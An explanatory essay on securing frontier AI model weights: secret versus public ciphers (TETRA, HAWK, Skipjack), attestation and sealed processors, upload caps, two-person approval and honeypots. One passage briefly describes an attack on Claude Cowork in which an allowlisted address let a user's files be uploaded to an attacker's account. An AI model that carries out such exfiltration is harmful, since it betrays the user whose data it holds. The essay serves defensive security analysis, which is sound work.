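A lab can also generate a new key instantly, while replacing a cipher requires new software and sometimes new hardware wherever the old one ran. But the old key still decrypts any copy of the file that a thief has already taken. A state agency could store the file and wait for the old key to leak, so the lab has to destroy old keys or guard them for as long as the old weights are worth stealing.

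In theory, a lab could add obscurity at little risk by encrypting the weights twice, once with AES and once with a private cipher under an unrelated key. This would not make the AES layer easier to break, but it would add code, and encryption usually fails because of mistakes in the code. When Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major encryption libraries, Anthropic traced them to programmers' mistakes, not to the algorithms. Far fewer people would have checked a private cipher's code for such mistakes.

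### Radio ciphers that stayed secret for two decades

TETRA, a European standard for two-way radio, shows what can happen when a widely used cipher is secret. Police forces, armed services, airports, pipelines and power grids around the world use it. Most of the standard is public, but its designers kept the encryption algorithms secret from the mid-1990s. The standards body ETSI showed them only to approved manufacturers, who had to sign nondisclosure agreements and protect their radios against reverse engineering.

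Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted the algorithms from an ordinary Motorola radio. They found that TEA1, the cipher for general use worldwide, accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a single consumer graphics card tried them all in about 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would have taken about 460 million years. An eavesdropper can use the attack without transmitting anything and can decrypt recordings made years earlier.

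The weakening was deliberate. ETSI's own expert group had evaluated TEA1, and one of the algorithm's developers told Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, that the short key was a condition for export approval and was plainly visible in the code. Secrecy therefore hid the flaw from customers, who had to decide what to say over the radio, but not from reviewers.

The secrecy probably did much less to stop spies. Meijer and colleagues thought it likely that hostile states already had the specification. After extracting the ciphers, they learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and had noticed the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. Millions of radios were in use and many manufacturers held the documents, so ETSI had roughly the problem Kerckhoffs saw in the French code dictionary.

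Meijer and colleagues suspect that TETRA's secrecy also discouraged researchers from studying the parts that were public. One of the two most severe flaws lets an attacker trick a radio into reusing the stream of random-looking bits that hides its messages. It affects all the ciphers, and anyone could have found it in the published documents. Researchers needed the secret algorithms to find another flaw. When a radio and the network log in to each other, they combine two partial keys, and an impostor who can predict one of the radio's random numbers can make the two cancel out, leaving a key of all zeros.

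Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in the core of TEA2, a secret TETRA cipher that ETSI reserved for European emergency services. TEA3, for emergency services elsewhere, has an odd entry in one of its tables that may be an accident. In *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3*, Meier and Stennes later found that TEA3's 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit ones. They saw this as a hint of another intentional weakness but could not turn it into a practical attack. From the outside, TEA1 and TEA2 looked alike. Both had 80-bit keys, came from the same standards body and were kept secret under the same rules, so a railway that bought TEA1 could not tell that its cipher, unlike a police force's TEA2, was hundreds of trillions of times weaker than it looked.

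ETSI published the algorithms only after the extraction, as *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* recounts. By then the repair was very expensive, because nobody can fix TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios, and switching to another cipher means updating or replacing every device on the network.

### A signature scheme withdrawn before anyone used it

Labs rely on digital signatures as well as ciphers. The holder of a private key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the file unaltered. Chips check signatures to determine which code to run. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would break most of the signature schemes now in use, so NIST asked in 2022 for additional replacements. One entry was HAWK, whose inventors published its design for anyone to attack.

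The signature scheme HAWK survived two years of expert review. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the nine schemes still under consideration. By June, Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it, working for about 60 hours with one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The computing cost about $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but Anthropic estimated that HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would remove the efficiency that had made it attractive.

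Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and released it on July 28. A cryptographer confirmed the result on NIST's public mailing list within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the first post, according to a newsletter by the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). No product used HAWK, so none had to change.

Two years of public review had missed the flaw, which makes the case weaker evidence for such review, but reviewers had been getting closer. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, believed that only a modest step had been missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. The model built on published work that nobody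 could have done if the scheme had been secret.

HAWK and TEA1 are not fully comparable, because anyone who read TEA1's code could see its weakness, whereas finding HAWK's took original research. The biggest difference was how much depended on each design when its flaw came out. HAWK's designers lost a competition entry, while TETRA's users had spent years transmitting under a cipher that a hobbyist's computer could break. A lab that designs any of its own cryptography should therefore want the design attacked before relying on it to protect model weights.

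### The seeds that nobody explained

A single unexplained number in a published design can cause trouble. In 2000, NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations that underlie much of today's public-key cryptography. To make the curves look random, their designers ran an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, through a scrambling function and built the result into each curve's equation. The NSA supplied the seeds and did not say where they came from.

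NIST printed the seeds in the standard, and they were never keys. People worried that the NSA might have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the NSA knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the suspicion had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how the agency could have searched about 2^70 seeds to find a curve in a hypothetical weak class.

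On October 16, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the curves' seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock. The seed of the most widely used curve, P-256, goes back to 1:52 a.m. UTC on August 16, 1997. Before the announcement, the most popular story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

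Valsorda, who had offered the reward for solving the riddle, reproduced the seeds with his own program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). He also calculated that the method leaves little room for cheating. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds. Even if the NSA had been free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had only about 2^30 options, a trillion times fewer than Bernstein and Lange's method needs. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency dropped the others, but Valsorda's figure of 16 allows for this.

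By then, few specialists took the suspicion seriously, because 25 years of public analysis had found nothing wrong with the curves. But Valsorda thought the speculation had damaged confidence in sound cryptography, and he now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival. The NSA could have prevented the speculation by publishing a sentence about the clock, and anyone could have checked it by running the generator again. Hiding the origin of the seeds did nothing to protect the curves. A lab has good reason to publish a detail like this if outsiders have to rely on it and attackers can't use it.

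### The NSA's classified ciphers

The strongest evidence against the public route is that the NSA has long protected US government secrets with unpublished ciphers, relying on its own specialists to attack them first. The SL5 Task Force builds its draft on public standards, but says that encryption devices the NSA certifies for classified information, some of which contain classified ciphers, "may be preferable" if the government will cooperate. The Task Force also lists as an open question whether the commercial certification it otherwise requires is strong enough against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

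Outsiders can seldom check how good such ciphers are, but Skipjack is an exception. The NSA designed it for the Clipper chip, which was meant to give the public strong encryption while letting the government recover the keys. When the government introduced it in 1993, its design was classified as secret and it ran only in tamper-resistant hardware. A small panel of outside experts inspected it at the government's invitation and reported no weakness. The NSA declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998.

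Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) circulated their first findings the next day, after several hours of work, in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. Skipjack runs for 32 rounds. Shamir (2005) and his coauthors later showed how to recover the key of a 31-round version faster than by trying every key, but they did not find an attack on all 32 rounds. The NSA's internal reviewers had correctly judged the cipher sound without any help from the public.

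Skipjack's security margin was thin, however. Public attacks reached 31 of its 32 rounds, compared with seven of ten for AES. The NSA may have understood the cipher so well that it saw no need for spare rounds, or it may have been lucky. Nobody outside the agency could have known which while the design was secret.

The chip's system for recovering keys did worse than the cipher. In 1994, while Skipjack was still classified, Matt Blaze of AT&T found a serious weakness in that system. Crypto Museum explains that it let someone use the chip's encryption while bypassing the government's access. The NSA's reviewers had produced a good cipher but let through a flaw in key recovery, which was the whole reason for the chip.

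Skipjack shows that expert internal review can replace publication for a cipher, but that doesn't mean an AI lab should try it. The NSA has a large staff of cryptographers, can decide who holds its devices and can order its users to replace them. AI labs are short of cryptographers. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the attack on seven-round AES and write it up. A lab that wrote its own secret cipher would have to design and review it without the NSA's staff, even though a better-tested cipher is free.

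### How a sealed processor works

None of these ciphers protects the weights while the accelerator is using them. Confidential computing is meant to do that by processing data inside a sealed part of a chip that the machine's owner or operator cannot read. Details differ between products, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes an arrangement in which a lab would load its weights roughly as follows.

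1. The accelerator has a private key of its own, which the manufacturer sets permanently into the silicon. The host can't read it. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, so others can recognize the chip. The accelerator can also make temporary keys inside itself for a single session.
2. When the accelerator starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that runs everything else, and rejects any firmware without a valid one. It also records a fingerprint of the code it has loaded. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the code, and changing even one character of the code gives a different number.
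3. The accelerator signs these fingerprints with its protected key. The signed statement is the attestation. The lab's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match code the lab has approved. A fresh random number in each exchange stops an attacker from replaying an old attestation.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this accelerator can read it. The accelerator shuts the host out of the memory it is about to use and then decrypts the weights.
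5. The model computes its answer. The accelerator encrypts the answer and only then lets the host back into that memory.

The procedure should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the keys, and in that sense sealed processors follow Kerckhoffs's principle. But Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change the key at will, and the chip's key is permanent. If someone extracts it, the lab can only stop trusting that chip. The procedure also doesn't stop data from leaving as legitimate answers, so the Task Force wants strict limits on outgoing data as well.

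### What a signed fingerprint proves

An attestation proves which code a chip is running, but not that the code is safe. A program could decrypt the weights correctly and then copy them to memory that the host can read, and a genuine chip would still sign the program's fingerprint. Someone who checks the signature without knowing what the program does can learn only whether the program has changed since the last check.

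Whether the code has to be public depends on who relies on the attestation. A lab that rents accelerators from a cloud company can write the program itself, compute its fingerprint and release the weights' key only to chips that report the same fingerprint, without publishing anything. It still depends on the manufacturer's firmware, which it can't judge unless the manufacturer publishes the code or lets someone audit it. An outsider who wants assurance about the lab's own servers needs access to the lab's program as well.

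Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, gives outsiders more to inspect. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process, and Apple promised that not even its own staff would be able to read them. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation against a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to the log but can't quietly remove or change them. Apple also lets researchers inspect the logged software, has released the source code of some security-critical parts, and offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

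The public log matters because Apple controls both the servers and the signatures. Without it, Apple, or a government putting pressure on Apple, could run a special version of the software on a few servers to spy on a few users, and those servers would still produce valid attestations. With the log, phones wouldn't connect to servers running the special version unless Apple had listed it where researchers could find it. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, because researchers can't tell from the software whether a chip does what its maker says.

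Private Cloud Compute protects users' requests from the company that runs the servers. A lab that wants to protect its weights from a cloud operator would use the same mechanism in reverse, and rival governments could in principle use it to check each other's data centers.

Publishing all the code could harm a lab, because the programs that run a frontier model contain efficiency techniques that the lab wants to protect. It could instead put the functions that guard the weights into a small separate program, publish that, and confine the rest of the code so that it cannot send data out on its own. If that proves impossible, the lab could show all the code to outside auditors, who would then vouch for a particular fingerprint. Their assurance would cover only the version they had read, so they would have to review each update.

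### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

In the fall of 2025, academic teams published three attacks on sealed processors in servers. All three require physical access to the machine, but the equipment was cheap.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Read and altered protected memory on Intel chips, and defeated attestation on AMD chips |
| WireTap | Under about $1,000 | Extracted the attestation key of an Intel server chip |
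| TEE.fail | Under about $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems, in some cases attestation keys, and used them to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips |

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single broken machine. Whoever holds it can make an unprotected computer pass for a sealed one and request the key to the weights from the lab's server. The lab can reduce this risk by accepting only chips that it has registered and keeps under guard, but a data center technician would still be well placed to attack one of those. Sealed processors therefore protect much better against a hacker who has taken over the host remotely than against someone with physical access to it.

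Commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes, and they say so publicly. A lab that reads the vendors' documentation can learn that it also needs guards and locked racks. If the vendors had kept their assumptions secret, the attacks would have worked just as well and the lab would have had less warning.

It is less clear whether closed firmware helped or hurt. The three attacks targeted the memory that the processors use, so hiding the firmware would probably not have stopped them. The TETRA radio is a better test. Motorola had delivered the secret ciphers as an encrypted module that ran only in the sealed part of a Texas Instruments chip, and the chip maker had documented that part sparsely. Meijer and colleagues still extracted the ciphers. They took over the radio's main processor through a software bug and moved on to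 a second processor, because nobody had switched on the memory protection between the two. Then they measured tiny differences in how long the sealed part took to decrypt data and worked out the module's AES key from them, without having to break AES itself.

The obstacles did slow the researchers down. Meijer and colleagues had avoided radios whose ciphers seemed to be built into the hardware, because reverse engineering those would have taken much more time and money. So closed designs can delay an attacker, especially in hardware. But a state agency can work through the delay, which often stops outside researchers who might have reported the missing memory protection years earlier. AI labs have a further problem, because nobody can fully interpret an attestation that includes the fingerprint of closed firmware. On this evidence, closed firmware probably hurts a lab more than it helps,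 unless the manufacturer has let competent outsiders examine it in private.

### What the SL5 draft asks of chips

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes attackers who may control the host, tap the cables and get at the hardware itself. To protect weights against them, the Task Force wants labs to write several features into their contracts for accelerators:

- a permanent identity and protected storage for keys, so that the accelerator can produce attestations without relying on the host;
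- control over its own memory, so that it can shut out the host even if an attacker has full command of the host;
- encryption of everything that travels between accelerators, because a large model runs on many chips at once;
- a check that all code carries a valid signature, from the firmware up to the small programs that do the arithmetic;
- protection against tampering for the parts that hold decrypted data.

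Labs could publish every item on this list without helping a thief much, and the Task Force has in effect already published it. Under the draft, labs would also put shielded racks around the machines that process the weights, because a well-equipped spy can extract information from the radio signals that chips give off.

No commercial accelerator met all of these demands when the draft appeared. The Task Force's main example is Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a sealed area in the host's main processor, whereas the Task Force wants the accelerator to enforce them itself. An attacker who breaks the host's sealed area can therefore weaken the accelerator's protection, and TEE.fail showed that this dependence matters in practice.

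The other gap would remain even if every chip ran only signed code. Running a model involves a long series of small operations, each of which may be harmless and approved. A compromised host that decides their order might combine them into a program that leaks the weights. The Task Force calls this a composition attack and found no defense against it in current products. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations arrive in an approved order, as a research design called Ascend-CC demonstrated in 2024. A lab could also merge many operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of the blocks can leak data. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complicated. The Task Force does not yet know whether either method will work for everything a lab does with its weights, such as training and research on a model's inner workings.

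A lab can't add most of these features after buying the chips. Manufacturers have to build them in before they finalize the design, years before delivery, and the Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A flaw found after the chips are installed may also take years to remove. Labs therefore have a strong reason to have outsiders attack the design of a sealed processor while the manufacturer can still change it, as cryptographers did with HAWK.

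## Limits on outgoing data and rules for access

A thief who has defeated the encryption and the sealed processor still has to move the model weights, a very large file, out of the building. A lab can limit the rate of outgoing data so that this takes years. It can also require two people to agree before anyone handles the weights, and let only approved programs run near them. These measures still obstruct an attacker who understands them perfectly, so a lab can describe them publicly with little loss of security. The names of the people with access, the exceptions to the rules and any faults in the measures are more sensitive.

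### A narrow way out

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested limiting the total amount of data that leaves the servers running a model. Greenblatt argued that weights are so much larger than most things spies want that a strict enough cap might keep an attacker with complete control of the servers from stealing them, while still letting the lab serve customers.

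Rinberg and colleagues point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that if only 10GB leaves a data center, no attack can have stolen more than 10GB. This holds however skilled or knowledgeable the attacker is, so announcing the cap doesn't weaken it. But the cap has to cover every route out, and the attacker must not be able to raise it. Someone who takes over a computer can change a limit set in its software, so at SL4 RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example cables that cannot carry more data than the limit allows.

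In May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced a first version of limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic called them experimental, while many of the other controls followed established practice. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed. The new protections as a whole covered criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic did not publish the limit itself, but it said that building the controls had forced it to learn how data was leaving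 its systems, which also helped it detect intrusions.

Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2025 protections still apply to Anthropic's models, that the company's security must now cover insider threats, and that its recommendations for the industry mention SL4.

### How long a theft would take

Some researchers need to run their own code on the weights. At SL3, RAND would let them do so on a server whose total output stays below, say, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. RAND gives the example of a 400KB hourly limit. (It describes this as about 100 bits per second, but the rate is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, per second.) At most 3.5GB could leave in a year at that rate, and copying out a 1TB file would take about 285 years.

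A thief doesn't need the whole file, however. If the lab stores each weight as a 16-bit number, a copy with only 4 bits per weight may still perform well, and it takes up 250GB. Many models also consist partly of "experts," groups of weights that the model uses only for some words, and RAND warns that perhaps a quarter of the weights could provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 250GB copy, or 62.5GB, would take about 18 years to send out, and by then the model would probably be worthless.

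RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1GB of output a month and fixing the number of accounts, for example at 50. One account would need more than five years to take 62.5GB. Fifty accounts working together, or one attacker who had hijacked them all, would need just over five weeks. If researchers could use a month's quota in a day, the attacker could use all 50 quotas on the last day of one month and start on the next month's the following morning. The lab therefore has to cap total output as well as each researcher's output. RAND's cap at SL4 limits the total because it covers all connections to the outside.

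The table shows how long it would take to steal a 1TB model under different limits if the thief used the whole allowance.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1TB) | Reduced copy (62.5GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400KB an hour from one server | 285 years | 18 years |
| SL3: 50 accounts with 1GB a month each | 20 months | 5 weeks |
| SL4: 5 percent of the full file a year | 20 years | 15 months |
| SL4: 5 percent of the reduced copy a year | 320 years | 20 years |
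| SL5: 50GB a month from an isolated network | 20 months | 5 weeks |

The two SL4 rows differ only in which size the lab uses for its calculation. RAND gives 5 percent as an example and says more research is needed to set the right figure. It advises labs to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file. A lab that ignored this advice could meet the 5 percent limit and still lose a working copy in little more than a year.

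At SL5, people provide most of the protection, so the limit works differently from the SL4 one, which looks stricter. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and RAND expects such transfers to be rare. Each disk that carries data out may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, or 10GB in this example, which limits how much the reviewers can miss. A thief would have to get seven disks of stolen weights past them.

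Thieves may be able to shrink the file further. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimated in 2024 that a thief could make a model up to 16 times smaller with little loss, since the compressed version wouldn't need to run efficiently. That is as much as RAND's two reductions combined. If the thief could also leave out three quarters of the weights, less than 16GB would be enough, and the 18 years would shrink to about four and a half. It isn't clear that the two reductions can be combined in full, but a lab would be unwise to set its cap assuming they can't. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defenses.

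### Room for customers' answers

A lab that sells access to a model has to let its answers out, so the cap on outgoing data must leave room for them. The cap works only if those answers are not vastly larger in total than the weights. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that the two were of comparable scale for a lab's most capable model. A commenter on his post calculated that an attacker who hid 128 bytes of a 640GB model in every conversation would need more than 40 years to steal it at 10 million conversations a month, but only about five months at a billion. A limit on each conversation therefore protects a model less as its use grows.

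Compression can also help the defender, because text is easier to compress than weights. A language model can predict much of a text, so the compressed file needs to record little more than what the model fails to predict. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that labs could compress their answers and lower the cap on outgoing data, with the strictest caps for the most capable models. In their most restrictive arrangement, the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full text for the customer. If each customer request needed ten yes-or-no answers, at one bit each, a billion requests would release only 1.25GB. Customers would presumably lose some of the stronger model's ability, and the lab would have to decide whether the added security justified that loss.

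The lab can also check that outgoing data is really an answer to a request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every outgoing message match an incoming request, so that a compromised server cannot start sending data on its own. An attacker could still hide data inside genuine-looking answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that checks on the answers can slow such leaks enough to hinder bulk theft of weights, but not enough to stop small secrets from getting out.

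A cap on outgoing data does a great deal to protect the weights but almost nothing to protect small secrets such as encryption keys and research know-how. At 400KB an hour, a thief could send out a 256-bit encryption key in about a third of a second and 2KB of code in 18 seconds. A thief who had already obtained an encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere would need only the key. Research know-how can leave just as quickly. As Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, pointed out in *Security*, an insight may take up only a couple of lines of code.

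### Weight enclaves and isolated networks

The Task Force designs its whole network around a cap of this kind. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* puts every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave," an isolated part of a larger network that itself has no connection to the outside world. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, so that a theft would fail even if nobody noticed it. Staff train and run models inside the enclaves and do most other work in the larger network.

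The Task Force admits that a cap on outgoing data relies on the weights being much larger than the results that must leave. If they are not, a lab needs other controls. To save capacity, a lab could remove the model's working notes before an answer leaves, or send out only summaries of its results. The strongest model could also plan experiments inside the enclave for weaker models to carry out outside it. The Task Force has not yet settled on figures for the cap.

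Training one model in several places would become much harder. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, and any data over the limit has to travel on encrypted disks under guard. A full update to every weight is about as large as the weights themselves, so sending one would use up 20 years of a 5 percent annual allowance. The Task Force accepts that such training may be infeasible, or may need new methods, such as exchanging updates by disk once a day.

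RAND offers an isolated network as early as SL3 for engineers who want to run any code they like on the weights and see all the results. They work in a room where the computers have no outside connection and nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. A person can't remember or write down enough of the weights to matter. The weak point is whatever people carry in or out of the room. RAND cites reports that the attackers who used Stuxnet against Iran's nuclear program allegedly set up several front companies to get a single mechanic with a USB device into the Natanz plant.

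An isolated network can't serve the public, so RAND proposed devices that would store the weights and answer requests but have no way to output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. A year later, Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all.

### Two people's consent

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. RAND similarly recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve any full copy of the weights. It recommends similar rules for changes to the code that protects the weights, and at SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled several employees'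 computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

Cryptography can enforce this kind of consent, as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests. One simple method splits a key between two people. The lab draws a random string of bits as long as the key and gives it to the first person. It then flips every bit of the key where the random string has a 1, and gives the result to the second person. Each half looks random, but the two together restore the key. Someone who holds only one half can't work out the key, even if they know how the method works.

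Requiring approval from two people helps most when few people have the right to approve. Suppose, for example, that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of corrupting or hacking each approver, independently of the others.

| People with approval rights | Attacker controls at least one | Attacker controls at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights, 50 work on the isolated network and 100 run their own code through the output-limited server. Some of the experts it consulted thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to perhaps the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

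The table is also optimistic because the chances are not independent. One flaw in the approval software could expose everyone, and a colleague who approves every request without reading it adds no protection. RAND insists that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for instance by using an emergency command to force a change through.

### Lists of approved programs

An allowlist names the programs that may run on a computer and blocks everything else. Anthropic uses allowlists on employees' devices and says they block less sophisticated malware when combined with other software. The Task Force wants much stricter allowlists inside weight enclaves. Staff there would have to test and cryptographically sign every program before it could run, and could not write and run code interactively.

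Publishing such a list would show attackers which programs to search for flaws, but keeping the list short probably protects a lab more than hiding it. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, because it depends on so much other code, and says labs would have to make a very significant effort to secure that software or build their own.

Attackers can also misuse something the lab has approved. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that by default could send data only to listed internet addresses (Willison, *14th January 2026*). The security company Prompt Armor had found that one of these addresses, Anthropic's own, would accept uploads of a user's files to an attacker's account. The list worked as designed, but whoever approved that address had evidently not foreseen this use.

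### Layers that don't depend on each other

Any of these measures can fail, so RAND asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should stay secure even if an attacker has completely undermined all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the lab must treat the whole system as having failed. This is stricter than Kerckhoffs's principle, because the defender has to assume that the enemy has already beaten every other layer as well as learned the design.

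Additional layers of defense greatly reduce the number of successful attacks if the layers are independent. If each layer lets through one attack in ten, two layers let through one in a hundred, four let through one in 10,000 and eight let through one in 100 million. But if one attack in a hundred can defeat all the layers at once, perhaps by corrupting an administrator who manages them all, even eight layers can't bring the success rate below one in a hundred.

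Secrecy can create such a shared weakness. If one internal document describes the hidden designs that four layers rely on, a thief who steals it may be able to defeat all four. A low-bandwidth cable and a split key don't have this problem, because they still work when the thief knows their design. A lab therefore shouldn't count secrecy of design as one of its layers.

### The dispute over rate limits

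The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about limits on the output of systems that can access weights. Some called the limits an incredibly useful tool that would not significantly restrict legitimate use. Others said they don't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

RAND does not report the arguments in detail, but part of the disagreement may come from thinking about different systems. A research server with a few users can probably manage with 400KB an hour, but a public service with hundreds of millions of users needs a cap so much higher that stealing the weights could take weeks instead of decades. RAND also concedes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, would break its SL3 rules because they give users full access to the weights. If much smaller models became dangerous, the whole approach might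 stop working.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. Advances in compression help thieves when they shrink weights and help labs when they shrink text. Anthropic's experience shows that a lab with many customers can begin to limit outgoing data, but it is unclear whether the limits would stop a theft, because Anthropic called them preliminary and has not said how low they are. The case for such limits looks strong for research systems but unproven for public ones.

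### What should stay hidden

A lab can publish the rule that two people must approve access, but it has good reason not to publish their names. An attacker who knows the names can decide whom to bribe, threaten or trick. But colleagues will often know who the approvers are, so the rule still has to work when the names leak. The lab can also change the approvers, which makes their names somewhat like a key, though a rather slow one to replace.

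Exceptions to the rules deserve more protection than the rules themselves. Nearly every large organization lets some system or person bypass its rules, at least temporarily. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, without saying where they were. A thief would learn much more from the location of one backup line with no cap on outgoing data than from a full description of the capped lines. The amount of spare capacity under a cap is also sensitive, because a thief who stays within it won't slow anyone's work and may go unnoticed for longer.

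A flaw is most dangerous before the lab fixes it. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic about a flaw that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited to get a credential for its models. They had used the credential for work outside their assignments, and the flaw had stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic described the incident in a risk report in August, which let outsiders judge its response after attackers could no longer use the flaw.

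### Whether a known limit sends attackers elsewhere

An attacker who learns that copying the weights over the network would take 18 years will probably try another method, such as recruiting an employee, stealing a disk or training an imitation on the model's answers. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps in protection against another.

An attacker could also steal the weights from the companies that host a lab's models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights are no more secure than its computing providers. A cap on the lab's own connections would not stop a provider's employee from walking out with a disk. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 rules for isolating weights, although a more specialized service might.

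Keeping the limit secret has some value, since an attacker who guesses too high may waste weeks on a hopeless theft and set off an alarm. But the secret would be hard to keep. Every researcher with a quota knows its size, and an intruder can measure a connection's speed by sending data through it, at some risk of being noticed. Publishing the limit would let customers and governments calculate how long a theft would take, if they also knew the model's approximate size. The lab's disks and hosting companies would need protection from a determined state even if nobody outside the lab knew the limit.

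## Decoys, alarms and hidden monitoring

Decoys and alarms depend much more on secrecy than a cap on outgoing data does, because an intruder who knows where they are can avoid them. The case for secrecy is stronger for them than for any of a lab's other defenses. But a lab can still say publicly that it uses them, and hiding some of their details matters much more than hiding others.

### A fake copy of the weights

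A honeypot is a decoy system or file that no honest user touches, so any access to it raises an alarm. RAND gives the example of a fake copy of the model weights. The lab puts the file on a deliberately poorly secured server that no employee has access to. When an intruder finds the file and opens it, the security team is alerted and can start looking for the intruder before anyone reaches the real weights. RAND recommends honeypots from SL3 and wants better, closely watched ones at SL4.

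Honeypots should produce few false alarms, which is their main advantage over other kinds of monitoring. Suppose a lab's network handles a million connections a day, and ten of them belong to an intruder. An alarm that catches all ten, but also goes off for one in a thousand innocent connections, would give the security team about 1,010 alerts a day. A single access to a honeypot is worth investigating, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

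Encrypted weights look like random data to anyone without the key, so a file of random data of the right size could pass for an encrypted copy. The activity around a decoy file is harder to fake, since staff and programs use the real weights all the time. *SoK*, a survey of honeypot research (Bridges and Mitchell, 2025), describes a long-standing conflict between making a decoy convincing and keeping it safe to operate. A simple decoy is easier to recognize, but a realistic one may give the intruder a working machine from which to attack the rest of the network.

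RAND notes that honeypots are controversial and that many experts believe they are ineffective. It doesn't give their reasons, but one likely weakness is that honeypots catch only people who have to search for the weights. An engineer who works with the weights every day knows where they are and doesn't need to open a fake copy. An outsider who has taken over that engineer's computer can learn the location by watching what the engineer does. To catch either of them, a lab also has to monitor access to the real weights.

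### Locations that work like a key

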